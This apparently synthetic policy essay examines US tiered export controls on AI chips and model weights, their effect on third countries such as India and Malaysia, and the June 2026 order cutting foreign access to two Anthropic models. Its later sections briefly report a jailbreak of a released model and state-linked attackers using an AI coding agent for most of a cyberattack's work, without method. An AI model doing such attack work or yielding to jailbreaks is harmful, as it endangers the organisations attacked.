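# The legitimacy of tiered compute export controls for countries outside the bloc

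## Compute export controls and the countries outside the bloc

An export control is a rule that forbids selling certain goods abroad without the government's permission, called an export licence. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. The processing power of these chips is called compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules and grants the licences.

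Tiered export controls sort countries into groups and give each group its own limits and conditions. A group of close US allies can buy nearly as many chips as they like, and together with the United States they form what can be called the bloc. China, Russia and the other countries under a US arms embargo face the strictest limits. Most countries, including India, Singapore, Malaysia, Brazil and the Gulf states, belong to neither group. These third countries had no part in writing the rules, though the rules affect what they can build.

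### Why chips are controllable

Compute suits export controls better than the other ingredients of AI. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons. Training a large model takes physical infrastructure and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Sellers can withhold chips much more easily than algorithms or datasets. Regulators can also count the operations that chips perform to estimate roughly what an AI developer could achieve.

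Withholding chips works only if buyers have no other supplier, and so far few have one. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the H100 for Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. Zhang's *H100 white paper* lists the production process as TSMC 4N. The most advanced factories depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and US controls cover those machines too. China's Huawei is the closest thing to an alternative supplier. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, an analysis from the American think tank IFP, manufacturing bottlenecks will keep Huawei's peak production well short of demand inside China, which would leave little for export. Ansari expects manufacturing to stay this concentrated for only a limited time.

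However, a seller's power largely ends at delivery. US controls assume that someone can check how a buyer uses a chip and can detect diversion, which is when the buyer passes it on to a forbidden customer. Ansari points out that the controls provide no means of doing either. This gap helps to explain why the rules sort buyers by country. Officials in Washington cannot see what happens inside a data centre in Malaysia, so they rely on where it is and who owns it.

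### The parts of a control

A compute export control consists of a list of goods, the conditions under which a seller needs a licence, and a policy for judging applications. The list entry for AI chips, 3A090, covers chips above a certain performance level, regardless of brand.

The conditions can concern the destination, the end use or the end user. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. The same rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for chips going anywhere in the world if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or in Macau. A note by the law firm Crowell & Moring,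 *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), describes guidance from May 2026 that the licence requirement covers subsidiaries of companies from embargoed countries wherever they operate, so a Chinese company's branch in Brazil or France counts as Chinese.

An applicant's chances depend on the review policy. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials generally applied a presumption of approval to destinations outside the embargoed group and a presumption of denial to those inside it. Case-by-case review falls between the two and leaves the outcome to officials' discretion. BIS can change this policy without changing the list of controlled items or how it classifies countries. It did so in January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing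 Commodities* (2026), which, subject to conditions, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips. A third country's access can therefore widen or narrow even when its conduct and classification stay the same.

### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips belong on the list, BIS uses a figure called total processing performance, or TPP. The 2023 rule defines it as follows:

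TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, that the chip can in theory perform. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Longer numbers give more precision and take more computation, so they count for more in the formula. Manufacturers' data sheets usually quote speeds that already include the factor of 2, in which case TPP is the quoted speed times the bit length.

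NVIDIA advertises the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip part of the work when many of the numbers are zero and that, according to NVIDIA, doubles the standard speed. BIS counts only the standard, or "dense", speed, which Lockwood's table of chip speeds lists as 989.4 trillion. Multiplying 989.4 by 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800.

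The H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. On 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations often need, it is so much slower that its TPP would be only about 4,300. BIS uses the highest value, which for the H100 is more than three times the 2023 rule's main threshold of 4,800. A less powerful chip can also be controlled if its performance per square millimetre is high enough.

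The treatment of sparsity has caused confusion. *Computational Resource Control* (Pradhan, 2025), a brief for a defence research institute in New Delhi, notes that under the rule exporters must use the highest speed the manufacturer claims. On that basis it proposes a TPP of 31,664 for the H100, which would halve the number of chips a country could import under any fixed allowance. A separate note in the 2023 text rules out this reading by limiting the calculation to dense speed. The mistake is understandable, and it left a specialist in a country subject to the rule unsure how much that country could buy. One commenter had already complained to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that only a small circle of experts could follow the original 2022 controls. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation.

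### How US law follows a chip abroad

US jurisdiction over a chip continues after it leaves the country. The regulations cover "all U.S. origin items wherever located", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. If a company in Dubai lawfully buys American chips and then sells them to a buyer in another country, that sale is a re-export and can require a US licence, just as the original shipment did. A resale to another buyer in Dubai can also require one.

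The regulations also apply to goods that foreign companies make. A foreign product containing controlled American parts comes under US rules if those parts make up more than 25 percent of its value for most destinations, or more than 10 percent for the few under the heaviest restrictions. For some products, any amount of controlled American parts is enough.

The foreign direct product rule goes further still, because it can apply to goods that contain no American parts. It covers a foreign-made item if the item, the factory that made it, or a piece of equipment essential to its production is the direct product of certain US technology or software. For example, a Swiss company might design a powerful AI chip and hire a Taiwanese factory to make it. If the factory relies on a machine that is the direct product of the specified US technology, US regulations apply to the chip, even though the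 designer, the manufacturer and perhaps the customer are foreign. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the rule's version for advanced chips when it revised its rules in November 2026.

Even where the regulations apply, the need for a licence depends on the destination, the use and the user, all of which can change after a sale. A data centre may serve local customers at first and later rent computing to a Chinese company. Once that company's share passes 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, the operator needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies whether or not the operator took part in the original purchase. Under the regulations, compliance does not release anyone from obligations under foreign law, so a company in a third country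 can have to follow two governments' rules for a domestic transaction.

### Model weights and remote use

A supplier can also try to control the models that developers train on the chips. A trained model consists largely of its weights, a long list of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Enforcement is different for model weights than for chips because weights can be copied. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips, and a buyer who wants more must go back to the manufacturer. A copy of a model's weights can cross a border over an ordinary network connection while the original stays in place, and whoever holds the copy can easily make more. Control over weights therefore depends on keeping them secret, and a single leak may undo it permanently.

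Export controls largely do not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, because US regulations exempt published software and information. The Bureau of Industry and Security created a control list entry for the weights of certain advanced closed models in its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, but it never enforced the rule and removed the entry in November 2026.

Users can also gain access to AI without any transfer of chips or weights, by renting a distant machine over the internet. For many years BIS did not regard this as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion that placed cloud computing outside the regulations. BIS took a similar view of software on American servers, provided that foreign users could not download it. A Chinese company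 could therefore legally rent, in a third country, chips that needed a licence to be shipped to China. The data-centre rule of November 2026 narrows this opening by placing new duties on the data centres.

### The third countries and their interests

A third country is a state that is neither in the bloc nor under the supplier's arms embargo. Which states fit this definition depends on the rule in force. The AI Diffusion Rule left Poland, a NATO member, and Switzerland, a wealthy neutral state, outside its top tier. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) counts almost two dozen NATO members outside that tier. The five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 include Singapore but not Poland or Switzerland. In 2025 Singapore had shared the middle tier with Yemen, a comparison that Pradhan draws to show how varied that group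 was.

These countries differ just as much in what they want from compute. Many only need to buy a moderate number of chips at a predictable price for their universities, companies and public services. The limits may hardly affect them. According to the Carnegie Endowment's analysis, the 2025 rule would mainly affect the few countries able to build major AI data centres. Pradhan, who took a more critical position, agreed that most middle-tier countries needed less than their allowance.

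Countries that host data centres have more to lose. Malaysia and Singapore are in a region where governments have invested heavily in data centres full of Nvidia chips, and much of the return on these centres comes from renting them out. A host country can therefore lose business if a rule limits who may be a customer, even if nobody in the country trains a model.

India is the clearest case of a would-be developer. Its government planned a supercomputer with 10,000 AI chips and has a programme to build a domestic semiconductor industry, although Pradhan considers India years behind the United States, South Korea and Taiwan in chipmaking. A country with such ambitions may object to needing a licence at all, even if BIS grants it readily, because a later administration can change the terms.

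After BIS extended its licence requirement to the United Arab Emirates in 2023, the Emirati company G42 negotiated for months. In exchange for Nvidia chips, it gave up its investments in Chinese firms, removed Huawei equipment and entered a partnership with Microsoft. The Biden administration and Microsoft considered this an important success. G42 agreed to the terms, but it had no comparable supplier, so it is hard to say how much its agreement counts as consent.

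That difficulty is part of a larger question about whether one state may sort the others in this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies its rules by the national security of the United States. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the latest rule aims to prevent circumvention through data centers "in third countries". Officials in Brasília or Kuala Lumpur can understand this aim without sharing it. The rule also warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and tighter licensing. Such threats may secure compliance, but a rule is legitimate only if those it affects have good reason to accept it apart from the penalties.

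The other question is whether the sorting makes the world safer. Its defenders argue that it keeps the most capable systems in trusted hands. Pradhan suggests that it may instead speed up independent development in the restricted countries and divide AI along geopolitical lines. Whether that happens, and whether separately developed AI would be less safe, are empirical questions. The answers also affect the first question, because third countries would have a much better reason to accept a control that protected them too.

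## How the chip rules of 2025 and 2026 sort countries

In less than two years the United States has issued two very different schemes for deciding which countries may buy its AI chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 placed every country in one of three tiers and published the limits for each. The rule of November 2026 imposes no general licence requirement on most countries and names a few that US officials consider risky. For the eighteen months in between, Washington had no settled scheme and dealt with some countries one at a time.

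### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. The widest exception was for 18 partners. Companies based there could generally buy the most advanced chips without a licence if they certified that they would respect limits on resale and rental. Twelve of the partners are in Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland), and the others are Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand.

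BIS gave two tests for choosing these partners. The government had to have measures against diversion, and the country needed an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. Any government can work towards meeting the first test by tightening customs enforcement, but the second depends largely on how the US government sees its relationship with the country.

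The strict rules for arms-embargoed countries and Macau did not change. Countries that were neither favoured partners nor subject to those rules, including India, were in the middle tier.

A company's tier depended on its headquarters as well as its location, so an Indian company with a data centre in Germany would still have counted as a middle-tier buyer. Renting computing power would not have been an easy way around the limits either, because companies in the favoured countries had to certify that they would get permission from BIS before renting outsiders enough to train a model above a certain size.

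### What a middle-tier buyer could get

The rule expressed its limits in TPP. Each middle-tier country had a national cap of 790,000,000 TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. At about 15,830 TPP for each H100, that works out as follows:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The same division gives the other limits. Faster chips would have used up each allowance sooner.

| Limit for middle-tier buyers | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
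|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| National cap after an agreement with Washington | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| One validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

A university that wanted a few hundred chips would have used the exemption for small orders. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) let suppliers ship up to about 1,700 H100s a year to one buyer without a licence. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so splitting an order among subsidiaries would not have raised it. The buyer had to certify that it was still under the limit, and the supplier had to notify BIS before any shipment of about 200 chips or more. The exemption did not cover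 sales through distributors, which would have been awkward for buyers who normally buy from a local reseller.

Larger orders needed a licence. Each application had to include a purchase order, and most licences would last a year. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its cap and would then refuse further applications, which in practice meant first come, first served. In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS promised a public dashboard where buyers could have followed the total. The cap took no account of a country's size, so India and Iceland had the same allowance.

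The drafting left some doubt about whether the cap was annual or cumulative. One passage described it as a cumulative total through the end of 2027, while another had BIS adding up the chips it licensed "in a given calendar year". For a country planning a large data centre, this could have determined whether it had to wait until January or until 2028 for more chips.

BIS could raise a country's cap by up to 100 percent if that country's government gave Washington suitable assurances that it would protect the chips. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) rounds the original and doubled caps to 50,000 and 100,000 high-end chips. No country obtained the higher cap, and the list of qualifying countries in BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) was still empty in July 2025.

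### The validated companies

A company that needed tens of thousands of chips could apply to become a validated end user. BIS would vet the company once and then let it receive chips without a separate licence for each order. Companies from the middle tier could apply for national status, which came with a quota for each country where they operated. These quotas did not count against the country's cap, and several companies in one country could each have one. By 2027 a single validated Indian company could have had about 320,000 H100s in India, more than six times what the cap allowed.

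The rule was more generous to large middle-tier companies than it appears from the national cap alone. However, the conditions were demanding, and the first required a company's government to have an arrangement with the United States. If either government ended that arrangement, BIS could revoke the company's status, even if the company had guarded its chips well.

BIS set out the remaining conditions under 19 headings. An assessor recognised by a US government programme had to certify the data centre's security every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion detection system with a response time of 15 minutes. Twice a year the company had to account for its chips, facility by facility. It also had to end its dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies, follow US rules on outbound investment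 as if it were American, and keep former employees of the Chinese government or military from working unescorted in the data centre. A company could reasonably see the security and accounting measures as protection for valuable equipment, but the conditions on suppliers, investment and staff required it to adopt much of Washington's policy towards China.

Companies from the United States and the 18 favoured partners could apply for universal status, which let them build data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation. Companies with this status could place no more than 25 percent of their computing power outside the favoured countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half at home. For example, an American cloud provider with the equivalent of one million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia.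 That is more than Malaysia's national cap, and the chips would not have counted against it. A middle-tier country could therefore have hosted a lot of compute while its own companies remained fairly tightly limited.

### The reasons BIS gave

BIS's earlier controls covered small numbers of chips going to a few countries of concern. By 2025 the agency also worried about large clusters elsewhere. It argued that every export of advanced AI, even to an ally with good controls, adds some risk of theft or diversion, and that advanced models could help attackers build weapons or break into computer systems. In its view, spreading the technology in stages would give developers and governments time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the next one reached the rest of the world.

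BIS also wanted other countries to benefit from advanced AI. It expected the technology to improve healthcare, education and climate modelling, and thought foreign companies would find useful applications that American companies would miss. The rule put no new restrictions on using American models over the internet.

A further aim was to keep the United States ahead. The law behind the controls treats technological leadership as a national security interest, and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". A third country could also want safe, staged diffusion, but it has little reason to want American leadership. The quotas served both aims. BIS set them so that a validated company would be about 12 months behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models.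 That gap is sensible for testing safeguards first, but it also gives American developers a useful lead. Outsiders could not tell which aim BIS had used to choose the number.

### The gap after May 2025

On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS also promised to formally rescind and replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The decision followed protests from industry and US partners.

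Formal rescission took another eighteen months. Until then, the published regulations still required a licence for every destination, but BIS told exporters that it would enforce this requirement only for embargoed countries, certain other countries that it lists for national security or missile technology reasons, and companies based in embargoed countries or Macau, wherever they operated. Crowell & Moring attribute the May 2026 guidance on Chinese subsidiaries to confusion since the announcement a year earlier about which requirements still applied. Most middle-tier buyers could now import as many chips as they could pay for, but they were relying on a press release and a promise not to enforce the published rules.

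### A deal with one country

The United Arab Emirates agreed on AI cooperation with the United States in May 2025. Fourteen months later, BIS's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) put the result into US regulations. The rule removed the country from two lists of concern, one for chemical and biological weapons and the other for missiles, and added it by name to a group of close partners.

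Even so, advanced chips going to the Emirates need a licence unless BIS has approved the buyer. The approved buyers, listed in BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026), are the Emirati government's agencies, two Emirati AI companies (G42 and Core42) and eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Other companies may apply, and the Commerce Secretary is supposed to decide within 30 days.

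The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, and they must apply again if they have not become US companies by then. The UAE negotiated better access than almost any other third country, yet its best-known AI companies can be sure of keeping that access only if they become American.

To explain the upgrade, BIS praised the Emirates' export controls and said that American officials stationed there work closely with local authorities. It also cited the country's help in a recent US military operation and its investments in the United States, worth over $1 trillion. Other governments could copy the export controls, but few could match the investments.

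### The November 2026 rule, step by step

BIS issued the replacement on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so foreign companies and governments can object only after the rule already binds them. The Diffusion Rule had also invited comments after publication, but it gave companies 120 days before most of its requirements applied.

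The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls their risk of diversion "higher-than-normal" in one place and "unacceptable" in another. Neither phrase includes a figure that a government could measure itself against. The rule also restores the older licence requirements for the country groups BIS already considered sensitive.

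Companies based in the United States, and their subsidiaries, are exempt from the licence requirement for the five countries as long as the exporter reports the shipments. All other companies need a licence. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without one, while a Malaysian, French or Japanese competitor cannot. The Diffusion Rule would have let companies from close allies apply for the same universal status as American companies.

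At the other end of the scale, it is also odd that a Malaysian company needs a licence to buy an H200, just as a Chinese company does. Malaysian companies have needed one since November, and BIS (2026) introduced case-by-case review for Chinese companies in January. The licence terms may differ.

The Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". In response, it may impose import restrictions, tighten licensing or lower a country's status in the export control system. It may also put foreign companies and individuals on the Entity List, a blacklist of parties that generally cannot receive controlled US goods without a licence. Deciding whether a government tolerates evasion partly means judging its intentions, and a country with weak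 customs enforcement could have trouble showing that it was trying to stop evasion.

Countries that hope to design their own chips face another obstacle. Factories that make advanced chips must presume that a design is a controlled AI chip unless adequate evidence shows otherwise. The new rule gives designers in countries with a licence requirement fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A start-up in Brazil, for example, could find it harder to have its chip made in Taiwan.

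### Renting to Chinese customers

The limit on renting computing to companies based in embargoed countries or Macau applies in every country, listed or not. BIS reviews licence applications case by case above 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s.

The threshold is less than 2 percent of the smallest quota that the Diffusion Rule offered a validated company, and BIS had set that quota about a year behind the frontier. The threshold may be this low because the rule is meant to cover running advanced models as well as training them, but the rule will also affect a good deal of ordinary commercial leasing. BIS exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

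Operators cannot easily avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several sites. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres count together if their networks let them share resources and balance workloads as one system. The firm suggests that operators consider keeping the computing they sell to Chinese customers separate from the rest. Anyone who was already above the threshold has until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, or may face export restrictions later. Most of the compliance work will fall on independent operators, who now have to find out who owns their customers, directly or indirectly, and how much computing each customer uses. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expects these operators' purchases to come under much more scrutiny.

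### The evidence of diversion

The US government has some grounds for concern that chips will reach China through third countries. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was required. This risk has since drawn worldwide attention, and observers expected Congress to question the administration closely about it.

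People in this debate tend to conflate different practices. A dealer in Singapore who secretly ships servers on to China is smuggling. A Chinese company's subsidiary that buys chips in Malaysia for use there has moved nothing across a border, although it has needed a licence since 2023. A Malaysian data centre that rents computing to a Chinese customer may have broken no rule, since BIS had long treated cloud services as outside its regulations. Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's new statements about the legality of such past arrangements as contestable.

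The evidence as a whole makes it likely that Chinese companies have obtained substantial compute through third countries. It is weaker evidence that the governments of those countries were at fault, or that the five on the list are worse than their neighbours. BIS may well have better information than it has published, and a government that wants to get off the list would need to know what it is.

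### Where India stands

India's position has been different under each scheme. The Diffusion Rule would have capped India at about 49,900 H100s, and India could have doubled that cap through an agreement. The Indian government's planned supercomputer, with 10,000 AI chips, would have used a fifth of the original cap.

The cap no longer mattered once BIS stopped enforcing the rule. BIS's *Part 740*, which sorts countries for export controls generally, places India in four of the six columns of Group A, which cover members of international control arrangements and other favoured destinations. The licence requirement that BIS continued to enforce therefore did not apply to India, and India is not one of the five countries added in November 2026. An Indian company can now generally import advanced chips without a licence if it has no Chinese parent and does not rent too much computing to Chinese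 customers. The Commerce Secretary could change this by adding India to the list.

### Published limits or a list that can grow

Whether a country outside the bloc is better off now depends on what it values. Most have gained in the quantity of chips they may buy, because they no longer face a cap. The five listed countries have gained much less.

As written, the Diffusion Rule was easier to plan around. A buyer could look up its country's allowance, see how the company quotas would grow until 2027 and find out what security it had to provide. As BIS itself pointed out, its rules should be "transparent, predictable, and timely" under US law, though they should also be flexible. The November rule is much more flexible. A government can read the names on the list, but it cannot work out from them how close it is to being next.

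The rulemaking process has also become harder to follow. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" before this one. The remark does not establish who drafted the rule, but if it is right, foreign officials who deal with BIS may not have been talking to the people who wrote it.

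Still, the US government abandoned the published scheme after only four months, and even that scheme set no country caps beyond 2027. Publishing limits helps outsiders only if they survive a change of government. Suppose an Indian company wants to install 60,000 H100s by the end of 2027. Under the Diffusion Rule, it would have known from the start that it needed validated status and an agreement between India and the United States, and it could have put off building until it had both. Today it can order the first 30,000 chips without asking anyone, but it may need a licence for the rest.

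## Controls on model weights and on access to running models

Chip rules limit what a country can build, but the US government has also tried twice to control finished models. The AI Diffusion Rule restricted where companies could keep the weights of advanced models but let foreigners use those models over the internet. The June 2026 directive instead cut off foreigners' access to two models whose weights had stayed on servers under the developer's control.

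### The weight control of 2025

The Diffusion Rule's control list entry for weights, 4E091, covered closed models that took 10^26 or more computational operations to train. The law firm Steptoe put the cost of that much computing at about $70 million. The speed of an H100 gives another sense of the scale. At 989.4 trillion operations per second, one chip would need

10^26 ÷ (989.4 × 10^12) ≈ 1.01 × 10^11 seconds

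A single H100 running at full speed would have needed about 1.17 million days to do enough training for a model to be covered by the weight control. The 49,900 H100s in a middle-tier country's national cap could have done the same work in about 23 days, and the 10,000 chips of India's planned supercomputer in about 117. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely reach their theoretical speed, but a country could still have trained a model covered by the weight control without exceeding its chip allowance.

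*Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (Mince, 2025) and other legal summaries explain that the rule extended to certain weights that foreign companies produced on advanced chips made with US technology. Such a model might have come under US law even if no American had worked on it, so an Indian developer could have needed an American licence to send its own model to a branch in Brazil. BIS would have started from a presumption of denial, according to Morrison Foerster.

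Under an exception, companies based in the United States or the 18 favoured partners could receive controlled weights anywhere outside the embargoed countries. They had to store the weights in a facility that met the rule's standards for data security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting, as Perkins Coie describe. BIS allowed this because American developers may need to keep models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

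An American developer serving South-East Asian customers from Malaysia could have put a model's weights in its own data centre there without a licence. A Malaysian cloud company would have needed a licence to host the same model, and BIS would probably have refused it. Malaysians could have used the model either way, so the country would mainly have lost hosting business and any chance of holding the weights itself.

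According to LexBlog, a new "red flag", a warning sign that exporters must look into, would also have applied to cloud companies that helped a customer from outside the favoured countries train a model above the threshold on rented American computers.

The control on model weights, 4E091, exempted open-weight models. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight one. There is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a better one, but this exemption meant that the control would have covered fewer models each time a developer published stronger weights. BIS dropped 4E091 in November 2026 without ever enforcing it.

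### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026 Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, had two new models that were unusually good at finding software flaws. It had given Mythos 5 only to a limited group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies. It had released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse, to the public a few days earlier.

Researchers at Amazon then reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the US Treasury Secretary. According to the government, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

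The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required the company to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, a term that in US export law covers foreign companies and anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order applied to foreign persons inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone and kept its other models running.

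On June 26 a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. The exemption applied only to Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic described the organisations that regained access as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that international access to Fable 5 returned on July 1 with tighter safeguards. Rasser dates the public restoration to June 30, which makes the shutdown 18 days long.

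### A new use of export law

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. This letter was the first to cover every foreigner in the world.

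The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground is an awkward basis for cutting off civilian users in Canada. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

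Lawyers also doubted that using a hosted model involves an export, since the user sends a question and receives an answer while the weights stay where they are. BIS had kept to its 2009 view of cloud computing in opinions in 2011 and 2014. US law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, but BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

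The government could reply that a model's answers reveal more than they seem to. A rival can train its own model on the answers to a huge number of questions, a process known as distillation. Harvard Law Review finds a close parallel in ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not count giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

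The government could also argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the regulations cover information needed to develop or use other controlled items, which might include software for cyberattacks. This could justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify blocking all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether they could.

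The critics seem to have the stronger argument under the rules as published. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked the power. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's authority. The November 2026 rule avoids the question because its licence requirement applies to the chips in a data centre, not to renting them.

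### What foreign users could rely on

Foreign users had no published criteria to consult. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that even the company received no specific details of the security concern. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that BIS could have published the technical features that worried it in a temporary category of the control list, so that all developers would know the limit.

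Users had no notice either. Some businesses had built Fable into their daily operations and had to stop in the middle of tasks. As Woodward and Rogoyski point out, they usually had no claim against Anthropic, because the company was obeying the law. According to Rasser, Legion told the court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business. Legion could at least bring its case at home, while a company in Nairobi or Jakarta would have had to hire American lawyers and persuade an American court to hear it, which would probably have taken longer than the shutdown lasted.

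### How allied governments reacted

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in France three days after the order. According to Newsday (2026), President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that US officials recognised the dangers of advanced models, but called the order "strictly nationalist". He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. He argued that nobody would buy American AI if it might be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

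French politicians from the far right to the far left treated the order as proof of dependence, and one member of parliament called it a clear case of a "kill switch". The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, responded more mildly, praising US efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly and saying that European use of the best models was in both sides' interest.

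In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis disputes that the order was aimed at Europe. Christakis argues that officials first wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, and that export law was the only tool they could use immediately. The order restricted foreigners because export law does. This account of the motive is convincing, given that Americans lost the models too, but officials who face another emergency may use the same tool. Christakis also concedes that nationality is a poor guide to danger, since the order applied to a French engineer protecting a hospital but not to American criminals.

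### The case for acting fast

The officials had reasons to hurry. In 2025, attackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used its coding agent against roughly thirty organisations, and the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. A preview of Anthropic's most advanced model later found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. If a jailbreak had given anyone with a Fable account abilities like these, attackers could have used them during a month of consultation, and a public warning would have prompted attackers to look for the jailbreak.

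Countries outside the bloc also had a stake in these controls because they too face cyberattacks. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after a ransomware attack on its government, and poorer states with old computer systems are easy targets.

The facts of the case are less clear. Anthropic says the demonstration it reviewed revealed only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Christakis cites a newspaper report that some officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading. Officials may have to act before such doubts can be settled, but they can still explain their decision afterwards. Rasser proposes an emergency review within 72 hours, followed by a temporary order and a written decision within 30 days. Under this scheme, a narrow jailbreak might lead only to a patch and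 closer monitoring.

### Reviews before release

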